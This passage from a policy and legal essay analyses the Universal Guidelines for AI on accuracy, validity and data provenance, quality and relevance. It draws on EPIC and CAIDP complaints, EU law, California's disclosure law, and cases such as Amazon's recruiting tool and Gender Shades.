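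Dropping the term also made the guideline easier to meet for systems that keep learning, since earlier versions of the model may no longer exist. An institution can solve much of this problem by saving old versions.

### How EPIC read the obligations

In its comments, EPIC made the one-sentence principle more concrete by asking for benchmarks to measure accuracy, reliability and validity. It said developers should show that they have tested a system for reliability and for "external validity", meaning validity in the population and setting where an institution will use it. EPIC's example is a system modeled on young adults in the United States, which would probably not be valid for old people in Africa.

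An institution that moves a system to a new setting should validate it again. If the system performs poorly there, the institution may have to recalibrate it on new data or may have grounds for "terminating the model or system". EPIC also wanted routine checks for discriminatory harm, citing a 2017 statement by a computing association.

Experience with a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, supports the demand for local testing. Hundreds of American hospitals used the model, made by the health software company Epic (unrelated to EPIC), before anyone evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that when researchers checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors had not noticed because they saw the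 alerts one patient at a time.

EPIC's reading of the termination obligation is harder to defend. The twelfth guideline applies only when human control of a system is no longer possible, and the memorandum gives the same condition. But EPIC wrote that in employment the obligation also applies to systems that an assessment has found to be "unfair, invalid, or discriminatory". An employer that keeps using an invalid hiring model has not lost control of it, because the personnel manager can still switch it off.

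If an employer must ensure that its decisions are valid, and cannot do so with a given model, it can comply only by giving up the model. The memorandum also calls for assessment both before and during deployment, mainly to determine whether the system should exist at all. These duties lead to the result EPIC wanted, so it did not need to stretch the text of the Termination Obligation, which concerns machines that people can no longer stop.

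### The complaints against HireVue and OpenAI

EPIC first applied the obligations to a company in November 2019, when it asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate HireVue for unfair and deceptive practices. HireVue sold video interviews and games that scored job applicants for more than 700 employers. According to EPIC's *In re HireVue*, the company claimed to measure qualities such as "cognitive ability" and "emotional intelligence", and based 10% to 30% of a score on facial expressions.

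EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) says in three separate sentences that HireVue "has not ensured" the accuracy, reliability and validity of its assessments. This follows the memorandum's instruction to read the terms independently. EPIC argued that HireVue had "failed to show" that the assessments met these standards, which puts the burden of proof on the company. It did not claim to have tested them. Outsiders could hardly have argued in any other way, since HireVue kept its algorithms secret. The validity charge seems the strongest, because it was far from obvious that a face on video reveals emotional intelligence, however consistently a machine scores it.

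HireVue announced on 12 January 2021 that it would stop analysing faces. It attributed the change to public concern and said that the technology "wasn't worth the concern". It continued to analyse applicants' speech, intonation and behaviour (EPIC, 2021). EPIC reported no action by the FTC. The complaint may well have added to the public concern, but it produced no ruling on what accuracy, reliability and validity require.

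CAIDP filed the second complaint on 30 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI and halt further commercial releases of the model. Rotenberg signed as general counsel. *In the Matter of OpenAI* (CAIDP, 2023) alleges in its first paragraph that GPT-4's outputs "cannot be proven or replicated", which brings back the idea that The Public Voice had removed from the Guidelines.

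CAIDP also made a stronger legal claim than EPIC. EPIC called the OECD's AI principles "established public policies", a phrase from the FTC's governing statute, but described the Guidelines only as "recommended standards". CAIDP applied the statutory phrase to both. This is unconvincing because the Guidelines' support came from private experts and organisations, whereas the United States had endorsed the OECD principles. At the end of its complaint, CAIDP itself wrote only that experts and scientific societies "have recommended" the Guidelines.

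Even if the Guidelines did qualify, they would not be enough to show that a practice is unfair. The statute, which CAIDP quotes in a footnote, lets the FTC consider public policies as evidence but not as a primary basis for its finding. The FTC must find substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh, and a product's inaccuracy alone does not meet that test.

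CAIDP had better material in the same document. In 2020 the FTC itself advised companies to make sure their AI models are "validated and revalidated", which is close to what EPIC asked for in 2018. The law on deception also helps, because a company that advertises accuracy needs a reasonable basis for the claim.

The FTC later opened an investigation of OpenAI. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the agency demanded documents on public statements about the "capabilities, accuracy, or validity" of the company's products, and on the steps OpenAI had taken to assess whether its models might make false statements about real people. The firm's account stresses advertising claims and does not mention CAIDP, so it is unclear how much CAIDP's complaint contributed to the investigation. Such a demand does not establish that the company broke the law.

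### Is a chatbot's answer a decision?

The sixth guideline covers only "decisions". HireVue's scores helped to determine who got a job, whereas GPT-4 mostly answered questions. On a narrow reading, a chatbot's answer becomes part of a decision when an institution acts on it, for example when an employer asks the chatbot to rank applicants. The duty would then fall mainly on the employer. OpenAI could add that its March 2023 usage policy, which CAIDP quotes, prohibited automated decisions on eligibility for credit, employment and public assistance. CAIDP replied that a company cannot disclaim known risks this way.

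The narrow reading fits the text better, because The Public Voice wrote "decisions" and had scoring systems in mind in 2018. But a broader reading has some support. The memorandum limits the Guidelines to systems that affect people's rights, and a false statement that someone has a criminal record can affect those rights before any employer acts on it. EPIC also paraphrased the obligation in 2018 as a duty to ensure the accuracy, reliability and validity "of AI systems", which would include a chatbot.

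Accuracy is also harder to define for a chatbot, because it can decline to answer. Suppose two chatbots each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. The first declines to answer the other 30, while the second guesses and gets them all wrong. Both have an accuracy of 70%, but the second has made 30 false statements. An institution that wants to rely on the answers needs to know how often a model guesses as well as how often it is right.

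European data protection law does not address what counts as a decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (November 2025), published for EU institutions, distinguishes legal accuracy from statistical accuracy. Legal accuracy requires an institution to keep personal data correct and, where necessary, up to date, and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. Statistical accuracy is the share of a system's predictions that are right.

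A model can be 99% accurate in the statistical sense and still produce a false record about one person. The EDPS counts facts that language models invent as inaccuracies. The legal duty of accuracy therefore covers a chatbot's false statement about a person when an EU institution processes it, even if nobody makes a decision based on it. The regulation that imposes this duty happens to date from 23 October 2018, the day The Public Voice released the Guidelines.

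In the sixth guideline, accuracy has a meaning between the legal and statistical ones. The guideline takes its concern for the individual from fair information practices but applies it to decisions, which institutions usually evaluate in bulk. The EDPS links the two meanings by treating untested statistical accuracy as a risk to legal accuracy. It also recommends monitoring for "data drift", or changes over time in the data a model receives. This monitoring is much like the revalidation that EPIC proposed.

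Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is closer to the sixth guideline in form. It requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the system's accuracy and the metric used in the instructions for use, and the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks. The EU has postponed these duties. They are more practical than the Guidelines' command to "ensure" accuracy, because an "appropriate" level allows for the errors that every system makes, and an employer who buys a hiring model will have a stated figure to check.

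But Article 15 does not mention validity. Its duty to perform consistently covers much of reliability. A provider could meet the duty to declare accuracy by stating how well its system predicts a poor substitute for what matters, such as the costs that the health score predicted. A regulator might object that this accuracy is not "appropriate", since the Act judges systems in light of their intended purpose. The regulator would not need that argument under the Guidelines, which require validity explicitly.

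## Data provenance, quality and relevance

The seventh guideline sets three duties for the data behind a decision, and an institution can breach each one separately. For example, a bank might train a credit model on loan files bought from a defunct lender. To establish provenance, the bank must find out which branches and years the files come from and whether the lender discarded any. To assure quality, it must check that the recorded incomes and repayments are correct. To assure relevance, it must ask whether loans to farmers in the 1990s help predict whether someone renting a city flat will repay today, because even completely accurate files could be useless for that purpose.

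In the October draft, The Public Voice told institutions to "ensure data provenance, quality, and relevance". All data come from somewhere, so an institution cannot really ensure provenance, only find it out and record it. The final version makes this clearer by replacing "ensure" with "establish".

The phrase "data input into algorithms" could mean the facts about an applicant that a bank feeds into a finished model, or the records from which the model learned. EPIC took it to mean data "used to generate and refine models", which is mainly training data. The words cover both, but errors have different effects in each. If clerks mistype 2% of incomes at random in a million training files, the model may hardly change, but one mistyped income in a new application can lead the bank to refuse that applicant a loan.

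### From personal records to training data

Quality and relevance come from privacy law. The OECD's *Guidelines on the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data* (1980) include a data quality principle, under which personal data must be "relevant to the purposes" they will serve. The data should also be accurate, complete and up to date, as far as those purposes require. Some of the experts who drafted the principle doubted that relevance belonged in privacy protection. The group kept it because data can mislead when used for an unrelated purpose, and gave records of people's opinions as an example.

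The *Privacy Act of 1974* is closer to the Universal Guidelines because it concerns decisions. When a US federal agency uses records to make a decision about someone, it must keep them as accurate, relevant, timely and complete as is "reasonably necessary to assure fairness" to that person. Unlike the Guidelines, the Act lets her sue if the agency fails to do so and decides against her as a result, and she receives at least $1,000 if the agency acted intentionally or wilfully.

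Both older texts limit how good the data must be. The OECD ties accuracy to the purpose of the data, and the American act requires only what is "reasonably necessary". The Public Voice dropped these qualifications and told institutions to assure data quality without specifying the purpose the data must serve.

The seventh guideline extends the duty of data quality beyond the OECD principle, which covers only data about identifiable individuals and excludes anonymous statistics. When a bank uses a model trained on past cases, it judges each applicant partly by what happened to thousands of strangers. An applicant can correct her own file but not those people's records, and she may never learn that they were used. The guideline covers those records even if the bank has removed every name.

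Provenance is the other addition. It has a modest forerunner in the *Privacy Act of 1974*, which requires agencies to publish the "categories of sources" for each system of records. The more direct source is USACM's *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017). USACM was the US policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists. Under the statement's fifth principle, "Data Provenance", the builders of an algorithm should keep a description of how they collected the training data and explore the biases that collection may have introduced. The Public Voice listed the statement among its references, and EPIC's comments repeat parts of it almost word for word.

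USACM favoured public scrutiny of this description, but accepted that concerns about privacy, trade secrets or people gaming the system could justify limiting access to qualified people. The Guidelines do not address access, so a bank could establish the provenance of its data and keep the record secret.

### The dropped limit on secondary use

The draft guideline on data quality included a sentence that The Public Voice deleted from the final text. It would have barred institutions that had gathered data for AI processing from putting the data to secondary uses beyond the "original purpose of collection". A secondary use is any use other than the one the data were collected for, as when a supermarket sells its loyalty card records to a health insurer.

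The sentence was stricter than the rules it came from. The OECD permits new purposes that are "not incompatible" with the original ones, and any other use that has the person's consent or the authority of law. The draft had no such exceptions. Under it, a company that had collected a patient's scan to train one diagnostic model could not have reused it for another purpose, even with the patient's consent.

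It was also oddly narrow because, read literally, it applied only to data collected "for AI processing". It would not have covered the cases that probably worry people most, such as the supermarket, which collected its records to run a discount scheme, or a company that trains face recognition on holiday photographs people posted for their friends.

Still, the deletion left the Guidelines with no rule that limits the use of data to the purpose for which they were collected. The insurer could meet all three duties by documenting where the shopping records came from, checking them for errors and showing that they predict illness. The relevance duty does not replace the missing limit, because it concerns whether data help with a decision, and the shopping records may help a great deal. Data protection law fills much of this gap in Europe, but the American Privacy Act binds federal agencies and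 would not stop the supermarket.

The deletion is partly defensible because people who test systems for bias often need to reuse data. Obermeyer and colleagues' study of the health score, for example, reused records that hospitals and insurers keep for treatment and billing. A ban without exceptions could obstruct similar checks on data that a company had gathered for an AI system. The Public Voice could have avoided this problem by keeping the sentence and adding the OECD's exceptions.

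### Does data quality follow from accuracy?

In the memorandum, The Public Voice explains the data guideline only by saying that it "follows from the preceding obligation", which covers accuracy, reliability and validity. The reasoning is presumably that bad data produce bad decisions, which is often true but supports only part of the guideline.

An institution can have good data and still make invalid decisions. The health score predicted costs well from real records, but it failed because cost was the wrong thing to predict. An institution can also measure a model's accuracy without knowing where the training data came from, by trying the model on new cases and counting the errors. Provenance is useful mainly as a warning. If a hospital knows that a model was trained only on data from adults, it has reason to test the model before using it on children.

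The derivation also leaves out fairness, and Amazon's recruiting tool shows why this matters. Jeffrey Dastin reported in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Reuters, October 2018) that the company had trained the tool on résumés it received over ten years, most of them from men. The tool learned to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and Amazon later abandoned it.

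The résumés Amazon used to train its tool could all have been genuine, complete and correctly filed. Amazon knew where they came from, and they concerned the same employer and the same kinds of job. On an ordinary reading of the duties on data provenance, quality and relevance, the company could have met all three and still built a tool that penalised women. A more accurate record of whom Amazon had favoured in the past would only have made the tool reproduce that preference more precisely.

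Amazon's data were arguably not relevant, because a record of whom the company once preferred is a poor guide to who would do the job well. That is a fair reading of "relevance", and we can use it to find the fault. But doing so means asking what the data measure, which is again the question of validity, and the answer here depends on knowing that the industry had favoured men.

EPIC gave the guideline a broader basis than the memorandum does, calling good data "the foundation of fair, reliable, and valid AI systems". *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 36 sets of AI principles that includes the Universal Guidelines, also connects data with fairness. It lists "representative and high quality data" under fairness and non-discrimination, while it lists accuracy under professional responsibility. A survey's headings are partly a matter of convenience,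 so this does not refute the memorandum, but it suggests that people who compared many such documents saw data quality mainly as a way to prevent bias.

### Unrepresentative data

Data can also be unfair because some people are missing from them. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three companies' programs for classifying faces as male or female. The programs misclassified fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men, but the worst misclassified about a third of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru also examined two image collections that researchers commonly used to test such programs. About 80% of the people in one and 86% in the other were lighter-skinned.

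A test set that underrepresents a group can hide a high error rate for that group. Suppose a program misclassifies 1% of lighter-skinned people and 20% of darker-skinned people. Its overall error rate is 3.7% on a test set that is 86% lighter-skinned, but 10.5% on one that is evenly divided. An institution that reports the lower figure may believe it has met the accuracy obligation.

Buolamwini and Gebru did not have the companies' training data, so they could not show that a shortage of darker faces in it caused the errors. That explanation is plausible, and a record of the data's provenance would have let them check it. If it is right, the companies could improve their programs by adding more varied faces, whereas Amazon could not have solved its problem by adding more résumés from the same years.

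The seventh guideline does not mention representativeness, so an institution has to infer it from "relevance", on the grounds that images of one group are not very relevant to decisions about another. ACM's later *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (Baeza-Yates and Matthews, 2022) warns that even a widely representative dataset does not guarantee a system free of bias, because processing, user feedback and deployment can all introduce problems. It advises learning from "measures of actual performance" where possible and not only from past decisions, which may have been discriminatory. This advice fits the Amazon case well. Rotenberg and Kisselburgh, who had signed EPIC's comments, assisted with the statement.

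### What a record of provenance should contain

EPIC specified that provenance includes "a description of data collection and inclusion criteria". Its own account of Amazon shows why this is useful. EPIC wrote that the data came from "successful past employees", whereas Reuters described résumés that people had submitted. A dataset of successful past employees leaves out everyone Amazon rejected, and a statement of the inclusion criteria would have shown which dataset was used.

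EPIC also asked for an understanding of the data's "social and political history", which it considered essential for judging quality. For the arrest records behind COMPAS, describing how the data were collected might only involve naming the county and years they came from. Describing their history would involve explaining where the police patrolled and whom they tended to stop. This is the most demanding part of EPIC's reading and the most likely to reveal that accurate records reflect unfair treatment. But EPIC did not say who should write the history or how an institution would know that it had done enough.

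EPIC's second example, a Chicago programme for predicting who would be involved in shootings, is less helpful. The programme made the police more likely to target certain people but did not reduce crime. That is a reason to doubt it, but EPIC did not explain what was wrong with the data or how knowing their history would have helped.

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues had already proposed a more practical model in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), in which every dataset comes with a document like the one manufacturers supply with electronic components. The dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, and how others should use it. If the data concern people, the creators should also state which subgroups are present and in what proportions, whether the people consented, and whether they can withdraw their consent.

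An institution that answered these questions would satisfy much of what EPIC wanted. Yet Gebru and colleagues wrote that datasheets are not intended for "data provenance or version tracking", or as proof of what a dataset contains. The disagreement is mostly about what "provenance" means. In database research, it usually means tracing each item through every step of processing, while EPIC meant a description of the whole collection. The Guidelines do not specify which an institution must establish, though the costs differ greatly.

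### Training data from the web

Developers of large language models gather more text from websites than anyone could read, and EPIC's version of provenance is much more achievable for them. A developer chooses which sites to copy and how to filter the text, so it can publish its collection and inclusion criteria however large the dataset is. Scraped pages often keep their addresses and dates as well. According to *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025), sources such as digitised documents, audio from CDs and recorded broadcasts are harder cases because they often have nothing to link them to the original owners.

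A web address shows where a developer found a copy of a text, but not who wrote it, whether it is true, or whether the writer agreed to its use. Developers can document more than this if they are selective about the data they include. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text. For one part of it, the compilers started from a library of datasets whose sources and licences people had checked by hand. They kept only datasets that were in English or code, contained no model-generated text, and had an open licence and public domain sources. This is strong evidence that large-scale documentation is possible, though it does not show that a developer could document the far larger collections behind leading models in the same way.

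In practice, most developers record much less. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) cites earlier work which found that only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, declare their training data in their metadata. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) reviews music models, and 43 of its 105 table entries have no data label more specific than undisclosed, in-house or web-collected.

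Licence and ownership information also disappears as people build on each other's work. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) audited the use of permissive licences in 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application. These licences allow almost any reuse if the user keeps the licence text and credits the owner. Of the datasets with a permissive label, 96.5% lacked the full licence text. When a dataset had both the text and a notice naming its owner, only 27.59% of the models trained on it kept the notice. Applications kept a model's notice in 5.75% of comparable cases.

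These figures measure licensing, which is only one part of provenance. A dataset can have a clear licence but no record of how the data was collected. Still, an owner's name is about the easiest fact to pass on, and if developers lose that, they are unlikely to pass on the inclusion criteria.

The seventh guideline applies to institutions that deploy a model as well as to the company that trained it. A hospital, for example, cannot establish the provenance of training data if the company never recorded it or will not reveal it. Read strictly, the guideline would forbid the hospital to use most of the models on Hugging Face for decisions about patients.

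CAIDP came close to making this argument in its 2023 complaint against OpenAI. The complaint quotes a warning by Bender, Gebru and colleagues about "documentation debt", which builds up when datasets are undocumented and too large to document afterwards. But the five Guidelines it quotes do not include the one on data quality.

### Article 10 and California's disclosure law

The EU and California have since written parts of the guideline into law. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to train, validate and test them on data that is relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors in view of the system's purpose. This restores the link between data quality and purpose that the OECD made in 1980, and it explicitly requires representativeness, which the Guidelines leave readers to infer.

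Article 10 also requires providers to address the origin of their data and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. Providers must therefore know that purpose, which the deleted sentence in the October draft depended on. Article 10 does not itself forbid using the data for a new purpose, which is governed by the EU's general data protection law.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

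California's Assembly Bill 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including the sources or owners of the datasets, when the developer collected them, whether it bought or licensed them, and whether they contain personal information. The developer must also explain how the datasets serve the system's purpose, but does not have to show that the data are of good quality. Because the law asks only for a "high-level summary", developers could comply with descriptions too vague to trace anything, a danger that *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* describes.

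Amazon's tool scored résumés rather than generating content, so the Californian law would not cover a similar product today. Article 10 would cover such a product if it were sold in the EU from December 2027. Its provider would have to examine the résumés for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take measures against them, even if every résumé was accurate.
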